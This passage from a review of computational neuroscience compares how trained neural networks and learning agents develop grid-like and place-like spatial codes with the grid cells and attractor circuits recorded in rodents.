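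Whether a rat has "few" neurons depends on the area it has to represent. Dorrell and Whittington put the number of grid cells in a rat in the tens of thousands. If the rat needs to distinguish positions 5 cm apart, a box two metres square contains 1,600 positions, and the rat has easily enough neurons for a place code. A field 100 metres square contains four million positions, which is too many for a place code. The theory therefore explains grid cells as an adaptation to large areas, although physiologists usually record them in small boxes.

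### How several modules arise without place-cell targets

In the earlier trained networks, the target that neurons had to reproduce determined a preferred wavelength. Dorrell and colleagues specified no such target. They searched numerically for the sums of waves that minimise the nonlinear loss while keeping neural activity non-negative and limited. The best solutions contained several modules of roughly hexagonal grid cells. Three effects combine to produce these modules.

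Because firing rates can't be negative, the cells in a module end up with shifted copies of the same pattern. A wave dips below zero, so a cell has to add constant background activity to it. This background is the same everywhere, so it uses up activity without helping to distinguish positions. For a single wave, the background has to be 1.41 times the wave's standard deviation. Adding a wave with half the wavelength and half the amplitude, with its peaks aligned, reduces the ratio to 0.95. Each cell therefore benefits from combining waves whose frequencies are simple multiples of each other, which gives it a repeating pattern with sharp peaks. But the population can carry only a limited number of frequencies, so the cells have to share them. Shifting a pattern changes the phases of its waves but not their frequencies, so a whole module of shifted copies needs no more frequencies than one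 cell.

The two weighting factors produce the hexagonal shape. Very short waves are of little use because neighbouring positions need not be told apart, and very long waves barely change across the area the animal visits. This leaves a band of useful frequencies, and a hexagonal arrangement of frequencies fits the most waves into it.

Several modules arise because single cells and populations benefit from different combinations of frequencies. Waves with frequencies in simple ratios help keep a single cell's activity non-negative, but they also repeat together often, which makes many positions hard to distinguish. Periods of 4 and 6 had the same drawback in the one-dimensional code. The best compromise is to use simple ratios within a module and avoid them between modules.

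The theory makes predictions beyond the four main findings. It predicts that two modules overlap least when their lattices are rotated relative to each other by a small angle, usually about 4 degrees. Dorrell and colleagues report that many of the modules recorded by Stensola and colleagues have such small offsets, though they call their comparison rudimentary. The theory also predicts that the best patterns fit a whole number of periods along each side of a room. If an experimenter shortens one side of a square room by a third, a pattern with three periods along that side can stay the same, because exactly two now fit, while others stretch or shrink. Dorrell and colleagues found this effect in existing recordings. These comparisons are weaker evidence than successful forecasts would be, because the data already existed, but nobody had built the angles or the room effects into the loss.

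The theory fails in three dimensions, where it predicts regular lattices that experimenters have not found. It also describes the best code without showing that a learner would reach it.

### Self-supervised networks with several modules

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, who had criticized the earlier networks, trained a recurrent network with no position output in *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (2023). In self-supervised learning, the training signal comes from relations within the data rather than from labels. Here it comes from comparing the network's own states at different moments.

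The network computes its next state as

g(t) = σ(W(v(t)) g(t − 1)),

where v(t) is the velocity. A second, smaller network converts each velocity into the matrix W. The function σ sets negative values to zero and then rescales the state so that its squared activities add up to 1.

For each training step, the researchers draw a sequence of velocities and shuffle it many times. Movements add up to the same displacement in any order, so all the resulting paths end at the same place, and many also cross on the way. The loss is a weighted sum of four terms:

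| Term | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Sum of exp(−‖g − g′‖² / 2σ_g²) over pairs of moments more than σ_x apart in space | Different states for different places |
| Path invariance | Sum of ‖g − g′‖² over pairs less than σ_x apart | The same state for the same place, whatever the route |
| Capacity | −‖average of all states‖² | States packed into a small part of the available space |
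| Conformal isometry | Variance of ‖g(t) − g(t − 1)‖ / ‖v(t)‖ for small movements | Equal changes of state for equal movements in any direction |

The capacity term pulls all states together, so it seems to work against the separation term. Its purpose is to leave room for places the network has not yet visited. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the term is puzzling, because it can be read as reducing the entropy of the code, which information theorists usually recommend increasing.

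In the illustrated run, the hidden units formed three modules. The training paths stayed within 1.2 metres of their starting point, but the lattices continued with the same periods in arenas up to four metres wide. In another run, where most units shared one period, their joint activity formed a torus, as in a grid cell module. Several modules still appeared when the researchers varied the main settings over a roughly threefold range, although limited computing power prevented a wider search. These networks were much less sensitive to their settings than networks with centre-surround targets, in which the same group had found that small changes in the targets' width mattered.

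Without the capacity term, the network formed a single module. Lowering σ_g, which sets how different two states must be to count as separate, made units place-like. Removing other ingredients eliminated spatial tuning. The researchers write that they removed "each of the three loss terms", but their total loss has four, so the contribution of the remaining one is unclear.

The network's training depends on position, even though position is neither an input nor an output of the network. To apply the separation and invariance terms, the training program uses the true paths to calculate which positions were less than σ_x apart. An animal would need some other sign that it had returned to a place, such as a familiar view or smell.

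### Losses that preserve distance

The conformal term belongs to a wider family of models. A code is conformal, in the sense used here, if

‖g(x + d) − g(x)‖ = s‖d‖

for small movements d, with the same scale factor s for every direction. One possible benefit is even accuracy. If noise displaces the activity by a given amount along the code, the resulting error in position is the same wherever the animal is and whichever way the noise pushes.

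The condition alone doesn't select hexagons, because a square lattice can satisfy it too. If a population represents one or more waves of equal strength and frequency k, each in every phase, then for a small movement d, each wave adds an amount proportional to (k‖d‖ cos θ)² to the squared change in activity, where θ is the angle between the movement and the wave. A single wave, which produces stripes, fails the condition because moving along the stripes changes nothing. Two waves at right angles, which produce a square lattice, give a total of k²‖d‖² in every direction, and three waves 120 degrees apart, which produce a hexagonal one, give 1.5k²‖d‖². Something else must therefore favour hexagons over squares, such as the behaviour over longer distances or the requirement that activity not be negative.

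Pettersen and colleagues, whose model Dorrell and Whittington analyse, minimised

exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²) (‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖)²,

averaged over pairs of positions, together with a term for total activity. The exponential restricts the comparison to pairs closer than about σ. Waves much longer than σ hardly change over such distances, so they do little to match the distances between positions. Very short waves make nearby positions look unrelated. Intermediate waves do best, which gives the same kind of preferred ring as a centre-surround target. The modeller therefore again influences the spacing of the lattice, this time by choosing σ. If σ is much larger than the environment, the best code consists of place cells.

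These models avoid the implausible place-cell outputs, but some of their features remain unexplained. Hexagons appear when the activity term uses the sum of firing rates but not when it uses the sum of their squares, which Dorrell and Whittington regard as an unsolved puzzle. Training a network to path-integrate aligns the two groups of lattices that these models otherwise produce, which is good evidence that path integration contributes something a distance-preserving code does not. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) belongs to the same line of work.

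### A code for trajectories

The accounts so far start with a code for position and require it to be easy to update. In *Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing is explained by a neural sequence*, RG, Ascoli and colleagues (2025) start instead with movement and ask what firing fields must look like for the order in which cells fire to identify the animal's path.

They make four assumptions. A sequence of two cells stands for exactly one movement. The reverse sequence stands for the reverse movement. Other cells' fields surround each field symmetrically, so that the code resolves all directions equally and as finely as possible. Finally, the number of cells is limited. (Each "cell" can also be a group of neurons that fire together.)

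Because the number of cells is limited, an animal that keeps walking in a straight line must eventually reach a second field of some cell. From there, the same movement must activate the same next cell as before, so the whole sequence repeats. The sequence must contain at least three cells, because if only two alternated, going from the first to the second could mean a step forwards or a step back.

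On a floor, the symmetry assumption gives each field six neighbours, as in a sheet of tightly packed coins. The code then needs at least seven cells, one for the current field and six for its neighbours. One such code numbers the cells from 0 to 6 and updates the number as follows, subtracting 7 whenever the result exceeds 6.

| Direction of step | East | North-east | North-west | West | South-west | South-east |
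|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

From cell 5, a step north-east leads to cell 1 anywhere on the floor. A step east followed by a step north-west ends in the same field as a single step north-east, which is consistent with 1 + 2 = 3. Each cell's fields form a hexagonal lattice, and all seven lattices are shifted copies of one another.

RG and colleagues describe their result as a proof of why grid cells exist. It shows that a small set of cells can represent unlimited paths only if their fields repeat. The hexagonal shape is less surprising, because the assumption about symmetry and maximal resolution already implies six neighbours. Dorrell and Whittington add that the argument does not readily explain why there are several modules and in effect treats each neuron as either on or off. Still, its agreement with the wave-based theory is informative, because the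 two use different mathematics but both derive shifted copies from the requirement that a movement has the same effect everywhere.

### Whether the constraints are principles or further choices

Schaeffer and colleagues objected that earlier modellers picked a target because it produced lattices, but a similar objection applies to their own loss. They started from a list of the grid code's mathematical properties, including its capacity, well-separated states and ease of updating, and looked for a subset that would be enough to produce the code. Their result shows that a few abstract properties of the grid code can produce the rest. This is more informative than training on a target that already favours a particular wavelength, since no term in the loss specifies a period or a lattice. But it doesn't show whether learners in general are under pressure to have those properties.

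The answer differs between terms. Path invariance is close to a definition of path integration, because a code that depends on the route taken does not represent position reliably. Any useful code must separate places to some degree, although the choice of σ_g can turn grid-like units into place-like ones. Neurons directly support the non-negativity constraint, but artificial networks do not, because their designers can allow negative values. The capacity term makes more sense for an animal that will explore further than for one that never leaves a small enclosure. The conformal term is the hardest to derive from the task, since an animal could path-integrate with a code that changes faster in some directions than in others.

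Of the two successful models, the one by Dorrell and colleagues produced several modules with no conformal term and no explicit capacity term, so a model can do without either. Both models use non-negative and limited activity, the nonlinear separation loss and a separate matrix for each movement. These shared ingredients are the best candidates for general principles, but the two results are not independent, because both models use the loss that Dorrell's group proposed. Dorrell and Whittington point this out and say they know of no other models that derive several modules as the best code.

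The movement-dependent matrices are also a substantial assumption. They make it easy for a movement to have the same effect everywhere, which is the property shifted copies provide. Standard recurrent networks, which receive velocity as an ordinary input, have produced single modules but have difficulty producing several. Models with these matrices cannot reproduce conjunctive cells, because they carry the velocity signal in the connections. Dorrell and Whittington concede that exactly which constraints are necessary remains unclear.

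All three reviewers of Dorrell and Whittington's paper, whose comments *eLife* published in 2026, thought it overstated the experimental evidence linking grid cells to path integration. One noted that path integration is difficult to isolate in rodents and that even the best experiment, in mice with disrupted grid cells, can be interpreted in other ways. Dorrell and Whittington agreed to moderate their claims, but they still think the evidence as a whole favours path integration. This matters for the table of optimal codes, where grid codes appear only when path integration is required.

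Another reviewer objected to using one model both to discover what grid cells are for and to find the parameters that produce them. A researcher who adjusts the parameters until lattices appear cannot then treat the lattices as strong evidence for the proposed function. Dorrell and Whittington replied that a theory includes its parameters and remains useful if it predicts well within the range of those parameters. That is a fair defence of a theory of rat brains, but to support a claim about convergence, researchers must also establish which other systems fall within that range. They can only do this by measuring the constraints separately from the lattices.

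A reviewer also questioned whether several modules need the same explanation as one. If efficient path integration yields a single module, the others may serve a different purpose. Dorrell and Whittington accept that they could be wrong, but say no alternative theory exists.

The same reviewer pointed out that cells in a real module are not exact copies. Their spacing and orientation vary slightly but reliably, and their fields differ in peak firing rate. This variation could help a single module distinguish places that perfect copies would confuse, though it could also make simple updating harder. Dorrell and Whittington suggest that a theory that allows small errors in path integration might reproduce the variation in angles. They note that the recurrent networks of Sorscher and colleagues already show some such variation.

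## Whether agents that are never taught their position form maps

Almost all the networks described so far, including the self-supervised one of Schaeffer and colleagues, learned from a signal that depended on their true position. Agents that learn only from reward, or only by predicting what they will sense, provide a fairer test. If capable navigators converge on a grid code, these agents should develop one without being taught their position, but if convergence depends on shared constraints, their codes should vary with their senses and circuitry.

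### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents to reach a given point in 3D scans of real houses. An agent could move forward 25 cm, turn by 10 degrees or stop. It had no vision, hearing or touch, but it received the coordinates of the goal, and a sensor reported its exact position and heading relative to its starting point. It earned a reward for stopping within 20 cm of the goal and a smaller one at each step for shortening the remaining route, minus a slight time penalty. Its memory was an LSTM with no map-like parts.

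These agents were never trained to output their position, but they didn't have to calculate it either, because the sensor had already added up their movements. They had no knowledge of the walls. The test therefore measures whether they learn the layout of a house, and it provides little evidence about path integration.

In houses they had never visited, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Their path efficiency was 62.9%, where 100% means always taking the shortest route and a failure counts as zero. A wall-following algorithm that was always given the better direction to turn scored 46%.

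To test how far back memory matters, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt the agent's memory at each step from only its most recent observations. With just the current observation, the agent almost never reached the goal, even though it had access to its own position and the goal's. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, over which an agent travels 89 metres on average. Much of the useful memory was probably of where the agent had hit obstacles. It had no collision sensor, but it could infer a collision when a forward move changed its position less than usual. From the memory, a linear classifier could detect with 98% accuracy whether the last move had ended in a collision.

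The researchers then gave one agent's final memory to a second agent and sent it from the same start to the same goal. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%. It skipped some of the first agent's detours and sometimes crossed parts of the floor the first had never visited. The inherited memory helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start, so it contained more than a list of moves to repeat.

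The rise from 62.9% to 85.0% overstates what the memory contributed. A second agent that started with an empty memory scored only about 13 points lower than one with the inherited memory, so about 9 of the 22 points have another source. Part of those 9 points comes from the second agent attempting only routes that the first had completed. Leaving out the failures would by itself raise the first agent's score to about 66%. The 13 points are still good evidence of a learned map, because a memory that an untrained network formed along the same path gave no benefit.

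Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network, a decoder, to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory, showing where an agent could walk within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each plan by dividing the floor area it shared with the true plan by the total floor area the two covered. The average score was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones. The plans are rough, and some of their detail comes from what the decoder had learned about houses in general. For example, when an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a parallel wall to make a corridor.

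Among agents with a depth camera, the untrained one did slightly better than the trained one by the same measure (42.9% against 40.1%). But when the researchers averaged the accuracy for walkable and blocked areas, the trained agent did better (61.8% against 53.1%, where guessing gives 50%). They suggest that an agent that can see its surroundings needs to remember less detail about them. The result fits poorly with the idea that more capable systems converge, because the agents with richer senses and more efficient paths had less readable maps.

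The study provides little evidence about how the agent's memory stores the map, and the researchers made no claim about it. They found that ten of the memory's 3,072 values were enough to detect collisions with 96% accuracy, but they left the question of grid cells to future work.

A further experiment did require an agent to track its own movement. The researchers switched off the position sensor and trained a second agent to navigate using only the inherited memory and its knowledge of its last action. This agent often completed routes of up to about five metres. Reward can therefore produce path integration over short distances, although this agent earned extra reward for turning towards the shortest route. It is unknown whether its units were grid-like.

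### Reward-trained agents with and without place fields

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents that had to find food and water and avoid predators in an arena of 96 by 96 squares. The agents saw only the nearest 9 by 11 squares, and they earned reward for keeping their health, food, water and energy above half. A linear decoder could use an agent's recurrent state to recover where the agent had been and where it was about to go.

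In some runs, however, Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained the agents to output their position relative to the start. When they removed this target, performance fell in large arenas but not in small ones, and they attribute the fall to the agents' inability to predict their position. So survival reward alone did not produce an accurate enough position code where one would have been most useful. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents reliably learn where they are just by navigating.

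Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025) ran a sharper test of tuning in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*. Their agents learned from reward to find an invisible goal in a maze, using a first-person view. One version had a memory modelled on the hippocampus. Its visual input passed through 16 channels, each active only about 2.5% of the time. When a channel became active, it set off a fixed chain of units that fired one after another over about 70 steps. The researchers wired these chains by hand, while training determined which sights activated each channel and how the agent used the chains to choose its moves.

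After training, many units in the chains had place fields, largely because of the chains' design. A unit halfway along a chain is active a set time after the agent sees a particular sight. If the agent follows habitual routes, it is usually in the same part of the maze at that moment. The fields also mattered for behaviour. When the researchers scrambled the outputs of the 32 units in a later layer that carried the most spatial information, the average journey lengthened from 1,065 to 2,794 frames. Scrambling the 32 least informative units had no such effect.

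The comparison agent used an ordinary LSTM and unrestricted visual input. It reached the goal in 93% of episodes, compared with 86% for the agent with chains. But its units were active over broad, scattered areas and did not resemble place cells. In most of its layers, the similarity between the activity at two places hardly depended on the distance between them. Lin and colleagues think this agent relied more on searching for visual cues than on memory.

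Two agents solved the same maze with different codes, which is clear evidence against the strict version of universality. The result doesn't show which constraint produces place fields, because the agents differed in both their memory and the sparsity of their input. An LSTM with the sparse input succeeded only 56% of the time, so the researchers had no equally competent agent that differed in just one respect.

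### Learning a map by predicting the next image

An agent can also learn without a goal. Gornet and Thomson (2023), in *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, trained a network to predict the next image along paths through a Minecraft landscape of 40 by 65 units with a cave, a forest and a river. The network received past images but no coordinates or motion signals. A path-planning program chose the routes, so the network did not have to decide where to go.

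Learning to predict images can lead a network to form a map, because the next image depends on where the agent is and which way it is moving. A network that can infer both from past images will predict better. A second network, trained to estimate position from the first network's internal activity, had an average error of 5.0 units. The distance between two internal states also increased with the logarithm of the physical distance between the corresponding places, with a correlation of 0.83 between the fitted curve and the data.

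As a control, Gornet and Thomson trained a similar network, called an autoencoder, to compress and reproduce single images. They then put both networks in a circular corridor with two identical red rooms. The autoencoder confused the two rooms, while the predictive network distinguished them and located the agent to within 0.07 units on average. Gornet and Thomson conclude that prediction is necessary for mapping such environments. Their proof shows only that no system can use a single image to tell identical rooms apart. The predictive network had a memory of earlier images and the autoencoder did not, so its advantage may come from memory. A network that reproduced whole sequences of images would be a better control.

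Units in the predictive network were most active in compact patches that resembled place fields. Gornet and Thomson counted a unit as active when its value was in the top 10% of its values, then fitted an ellipse to the places where it was active. The ellipses covered 255 square units on average, about a tenth of the landscape. A unit whose activity was scattered evenly over the landscape would get a value of about 520 by this measure, so the threshold alone does not explain how compact the patches were. Most patches stayed in place when the researchers scattered the trees elsewhere. The study did not test for lattices.

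Spatial tuning takes different forms in other predictive networks. In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026), units in a network that modelled movement through a branching maze became tuned to whole branches, small regions, dead ends or particular paths. The paper does not present these units as analogues of neurons. *A 3D Isovist World Model* (2026) reports that a network trained to predict the shape of open space in real cities developed an internal signature of each city. The paper explicitly says that it does not claim a grid-cell mechanism or a metric place code.

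### Grid-like units from predicting the senses

Of these systems, only the network in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* is reported to develop hexagonal patterns without a position target. Half of its 2,048 units receive external input. This input consists of 1,024 sensory channels, a random fraction of which are hidden at each step, and a signal for the animal's speed and change of heading. The network has to predict the complete sensory input at the next step.

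The researchers first tried joining a network that forms place-like units to one that receives motion signals. The place-like units appeared, but the motion-driven half developed stripes and irregular patches. They then changed the design in several ways. They imposed Dale's law, under which each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, added noise that grows with a unit's activity, and fixed every unit's constant term, b in the standard update, at zero. With these changes, they counted 58 grid-like units, mostly among those without direct input, and 307 place-like units. The mean spacing of the lattices was 25.6 cm in an arena 220 cm wide.

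The grid-like units depend heavily on these choices. Without Dale's law, their number fell from 58 to 3. With trainable constant terms, no units met the criterion, although place-like units still formed. The paper's explanation is that a learned constant can quiet a unit without inhibition from other units. Hiding most of the sensory channels also prevented grid-like patterns, while place-like units spread to the half of the network without direct input. Removing the motion signal did not eliminate either type. The sensory input changes smoothly along a path, so the network can infer its movement from successive inputs.

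Place-like units appeared in nearly all of the 1,000 combinations of noise, masking and decay speed that the researchers tested, whereas grid-like patterns appeared mainly at higher noise levels. The researchers lowered the required grid score from 0.3 to 0.1 for this sweep, so its results do not show how often clear lattices form. The sweep also covered noise levels only up to 0.45, while the paper lists 0.8 as the default for its other runs.

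The network never receives its position as a coordinate, but its input already contains information about position. Each sensory channel is a smoothed random pattern fixed to the floor, so its value depends only on where the animal is, and nearby places have similar values. A real animal's view also changes when it turns its head. The network has to recode the position information in its input, and only the random masking hides part of that information.

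This smoothness does not build in a lattice. Smoothing a random pattern with a Gaussian makes the correlation between its values at two places fall with distance exactly as it does for Gaussian bumps of the same width. The channels have widths of 6 to 12 cm and no ring of suppression, so the theory of Sorscher and colleagues gives no reason to expect a lattice in an arena of this size. The preferred spacing in the new model probably comes from how excitation and inhibition interact inside the network, as it does in hand-designed attractor networks. The results with Dale's law and the constant terms fit this explanation.

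The model also behaves like the grid system in situations it was not designed for. When the researchers divided the arena into narrow parallel corridors, the lattices broke up, as they do in rats, and gradually recovered once the walls were gone. According to the paper's abstract, this happens without retraining, but the network continued to learn throughout the tests. The model also predicts that place fields in animals should stay where they are when the walls go in, even as the grid patterns fragment.

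Two related models formed grid patterns, but neither was untaught. *REMI* (2025), an earlier model from the same group, used partial supervision to obtain stable grid patterns. *Learning Grid Cells by Predictive Coding* (Tang, Barron and Bogacz, 2024) obtained hexagonal patterns with a learning rule that is more plausible for a brain than the usual training algorithm, but its networks learned to predict the activity of centre-surround place cells, which encodes position. In the version without movement, the hexagons disappeared when Tang and colleagues allowed negative activity or removed a penalty that kept activity sparse.

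### A world model with a built-in lattice

In *Vector Quantization in the Brain: Grid-like Codes in World Models*, Peng, Dong and Wu (2025) built the grid code into their model, although the title could suggest that a network discovered it while learning to predict its surroundings. The model represents each observation by the positions of several bumps of activity, each on its own sheet of simulated neurons. Each sheet is joined into a torus, so a bump that keeps moving in one direction returns to where it started. The researchers also specified by hand how each action moves the bumps. Training changed only the encoder, which converts images into bump positions, and the decoder, which converts the positions back into images.

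The periodic pattern therefore follows from the shape of the sheet. The pattern need not be hexagonal. If steps north and east move a bump equally far along the sheet's two perpendicular axes, each neuron's fields form a square lattice.

Peng and colleagues also let training adjust the codes, and the predicted images became worse, which they suspect was because training became less stable. The experiment provides no evidence that learning would have found the lattice unaided. On street-view images, the model's predictions stayed accurate over long sequences of actions, while those of more conventional world models deteriorated. This supports the view that such a code is useful once a system has it, as did the results from Banino and colleagues' navigating agent.

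The researchers propose that brains may also learn to attach experience to existing patterns. They cite a 2024 conference report of torus-shaped activity in the entorhinal cortex before any sensory experience. If that finding holds up, an individual animal does not have to learn the geometry of its grid code. Training a network from scratch would then be a better analogy for evolution than for a young rat's learning.

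### Where the untaught systems agree with mammals

The systems differ greatly in how much their designers supplied.

| System | Supplied by design | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues | Exact position and heading | Layout of the house, collision detection |
| Foraging agents of Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Local view, and a position target in some runs | Past and future positions |
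| Agent with chains of Lin and colleagues | Pretrained vision, sparse input, fixed chains of units | Which sights start each chain, how to act |
| Image predictor of Gornet and Thomson | Images along planned routes | Position code with compact patches |
| *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* | Motion signals, smooth location-specific input, non-negative activity, noise, Dale's law | Place-like and grid-like units |
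| World model of Peng and colleagues | Torus, effect of each action on the code | Conversion between images and codes |

The findings are most consistent about which variable networks represent. Training for reward and training to predict sensory input can both lead a network to encode where it is or how its surroundings are laid out, roughly as the theorems about world models would suggest. Even on this point the consistency is limited, since results for sighted agents are mixed and the foraging agents have difficulty in large arenas.

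The geometry of the activity partly matches that of mammals. In the image predictor and the agent with chains, nearby places have similar codes and distant places have different ones, as in a population of place cells. The LSTM agent in the same maze mostly lacked this property. Only the world model of Peng and colleagues is certain to have the torus of a grid cell module, because they built it in. In the co-emergence model, the average autocorrelogram of the grid-like units has six distinct peaks. This implies that many of the units share a spacing and orientation, as in a module, but does not show that their joint activity forms a torus.

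Single units developed place-like patches in three systems with different training signals, so these patches are a better candidate than hexagonal tuning for a pattern that learners find by themselves. Hexagonal tuning appeared in only one system, where it depended on constraints taken from biology and formed a single module. The hexagonal result favours the view that convergence requires shared constraints. The critics' objection may also apply, because the researchers were looking for hexagonal tuning and their first design did not produce it.

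There is no comparable evidence that the untaught systems update their codes as mammals do. Wijmans and colleagues say they have no complete account of how their agents build a map. In the agent with chains, the fixed wiring records how long ago a sight occurred, which is different from adding up movements. In the co-emergence model, the rate maps alone cannot show whether the code is updated as it is in mammals, especially since the lattices form even without a motion signal.

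## Whether networks and brains compute position in the same way

Rate maps cannot show how a code is updated, so researchers compare mechanisms by tracing which cells influence which others, or by disabling some cells and checking whether the system still tracks position. The earlier contrast between conjunctive cells in brains and band cells in trained networks is based on this kind of work.

### A bump of activity on a torus

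The leading account of how the brain computes position is the continuous attractor network. An attractor is a pattern of activity to which a network returns after a small disturbance. In a continuous attractor network, the stable patterns form an unbroken set that represents all possible positions. The network corrects disturbances that push its activity off this set, but not those that move it along the set. It can therefore hold a position without input, though small errors in that position accumulate.

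In the model by Burak and Fiete, the neurons lie on a flat sheet. Each neuron inhibits others in a ring around it, and all the neurons receive steady excitation. If the inhibition is strong enough, activity gathers into separate bumps, which form a triangular lattice across the sheet. The lattice is equally stable at any position on the sheet because the connections are the same everywhere. In one version, neurons at each edge of the sheet connect to those at the opposite edge, which makes the sheet a torus.

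The network shifts this pattern to follow the animal, using the direction-dependent connections described earlier. On the one-dimensional track of discrete positions, for example, the module with period 7 has grid cells numbered 0 to 6, arranged in a ring. Suppose that each cell has two conjunctive partners, one for each direction of travel, and that the bump of activity is at cell 3. Cell 3 excites both of its partners. The forward partner excites cell 4, and the backward partner excites cell 2. These effects balance while the animal stands still. When it moves forward, head direction cells give the forward partner extra input, so cell 4 receives more excitation than cell 2 and the bump moves to cell 4. The forward partner of cell 6 connects to cell 0, so the pattern repeats every seven positions.

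Accurate tracking requires the bump to move in exact proportion to the animal's speed. Burak and Fiete achieved this fairly easily with joined edges, even in a noiseless network of only 1,600 neurons. With free edges, the excitation had to fade very gradually towards the boundary. If it faded slightly too sharply, the whole pattern rotated, and the pattern also stuck in place when the simulated rat moved slower than about 10 cm per second.

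According to Dorrell and Whittington, theorists proposed attractor circuits for head direction in the 1990s, and experimenters have since confirmed them, most clearly in fruit flies. Before anyone discovered grid cells, Samsonovich and McNaughton extended the idea to position and predicted neurons with periodic firing fields, although they expected a square lattice.

### Evidence of a torus in the brain

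In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) looked for the torus in recordings from six grid modules in three rats. They reduced the cloud of points formed by each module's activity to six dimensions. To find its shape, they surrounded each point with a ball and gradually enlarged the balls. As the balls merge, holes appear and later close, and holes that last over a wide range of ball sizes reflect the true shape. A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules had these features while the rats explored an open arena.

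This result alone does not identify the mechanism. Any group of cells whose lattices are shifted copies of one another will trace a torus as the animal explores, even if each cell inherits its pattern from place cells or other spatial inputs. Recordings made when those inputs changed are more informative. On a wheel-shaped track, the lattices became distorted but the torus remained, and each cell kept roughly the same location on it. The average shift was 31.5 degrees around the torus, compared with 135.8 degrees when the researchers shuffled the cells. During sleep, the torus was detectable in five of the six modules in the rapid-eye-movement (REM) stage and in four during slow-wave sleep. The relationships between place cells change under such conditions, so a grid pattern inherited from them should change too. Gardner and colleagues conclude that connections within the grid system keep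 its activity on the torus, though inherited input may also contribute.

*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports that grid cell activity also covered a two-dimensional torus in head-fixed mice running on a wheel, even though the mice moved in only one dimension.

Two other studies weaken the case for inferring a particular circuit from a torus in neural activity. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* proves that an attractor network's wiring and its set of activity patterns can have different topologies, so a torus in the activity does not establish a torus in the connections. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) find that rhythmic firing plays a key role in making the torus appear in grid cell activity.

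### Evidence of shifted connections

The attractor account also predicts which cells connect to which. Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, tested this in 16 rats. They inferred a connection when one cell consistently fired between 0.7 and 4.7 milliseconds before another. Among 1.4 million pairs of cells, they found 144 likely connections from direction-tuned cells to conjunctive cells and 188 from conjunctive cells to pure grid cells.

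Vollan and colleagues measured the offset between the two cells' lattices in 85 of the connected pairs of conjunctive and pure grid cells. The offset averaged 26% of the grid spacing and tended to point in the conjunctive cell's preferred direction. The mean difference between the two directions was only 0.4 degrees, but the standard deviation was 55 degrees. The wiring therefore matches the prediction on average, but many individual pairs depart widely from it.

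Dorrell and Whittington regard these connections as strong support for the attractor model. However, Vollan and colleagues identified them while studying a different phenomenon, sweeps in the position encoded by a rat's grid cells. About eight times a second, the encoded position moves roughly 22 cm outwards from the rat's actual location, alternately to the left and right of its head. The sweeps extend even to places the rat has never visited. The conjunctive cells' activity depends on the direction of this internal signal, which usually differs from the rat's heading.

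The same wiring could drive both the sweeps and the slower updating that follows the rat's position. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* shows that an attractor network with shifted input from conjunctive cells can reproduce the sweeps if its neurons also become less responsive after firing. But the recordings show only that the connections can move the bump. Experimenters would have to silence the conjunctive cells to show that a rat needs these connections for path integration.

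### How band cells can keep track of position

Band cells appeared in some of the earliest trained networks. Cueva and Wei found units that fired in stripes, usually parallel to a wall. They noted that Krupic and colleagues had reported in 2012 that a substantial share of entorhinal cells showed band-like firing, although the stripes in those recordings were less distinct than in the network.

A set of band cells with the same stripes, shifted by different amounts, forms a ring. The position of the activity bump on the ring tracks how far the animal has moved across the stripes, and movement along the stripes doesn't change it. Suppose three such sets have stripes 40 cm apart and measure movement in directions 120 degrees apart. Moving 40 cm in a set's direction takes its bump once around the ring. The table shows how far each bump moves when the animal takes a 10 cm step.

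| Step | Ring that measures movement east | Ring turned 120 degrees | Ring turned 240 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | +90° | −45° | −45° |
| North | 0° | +78° | −78° |
| West | −90° | +45° | +45° |

The three changes always add up to zero, so any two rings determine the third. Two rings are enough to track position on a floor, although their readings repeat with the stripes. Each ring has to integrate only one number.

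A grid-like unit can then get its pattern from the rings by adding input from one band cell in each set. It is most active where the three sets of stripes cross, and these crossings form a hexagonal lattice with fields 46 cm apart. The unit tracks position accurately but plays no part in updating the network's estimate of position.

This arrangement also produces a torus, because it combines two independent loops. A test like that of Gardner and colleagues would therefore find the same shape in the activity of the band cells as in that of a grid cell module.

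### Removing units from trained networks

According to Dorrell and Whittington, Schøyen and colleagues found in 2023 that standard recurrent networks rely on band cells and can still path-integrate without their grid-like units. In a hand-designed attractor network, however, the grid cells are essential. The experiment described earlier on mice with disrupted grid cells suggests, less conclusively, that these cells matter in brains too.

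In *Self-Supervised Grid Cells Without Path Integration*, Pettersen and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network to preserve distances, then cut the velocity input to selected groups of units. The more grid-like the units were, the less they contributed to path integration, and band cells contributed substantially more.

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, traced the flow of information by cutting connections between groups of units. Velocity signals first reach the band cells, which integrate them together with the grid-like units. The grid-like units output the location. Dorrell and Whittington interpret this as splitting a two-dimensional problem into two one-dimensional ones, each solved by a ring attractor. The training target then favours grid-like units, which the network builds from the band cells.

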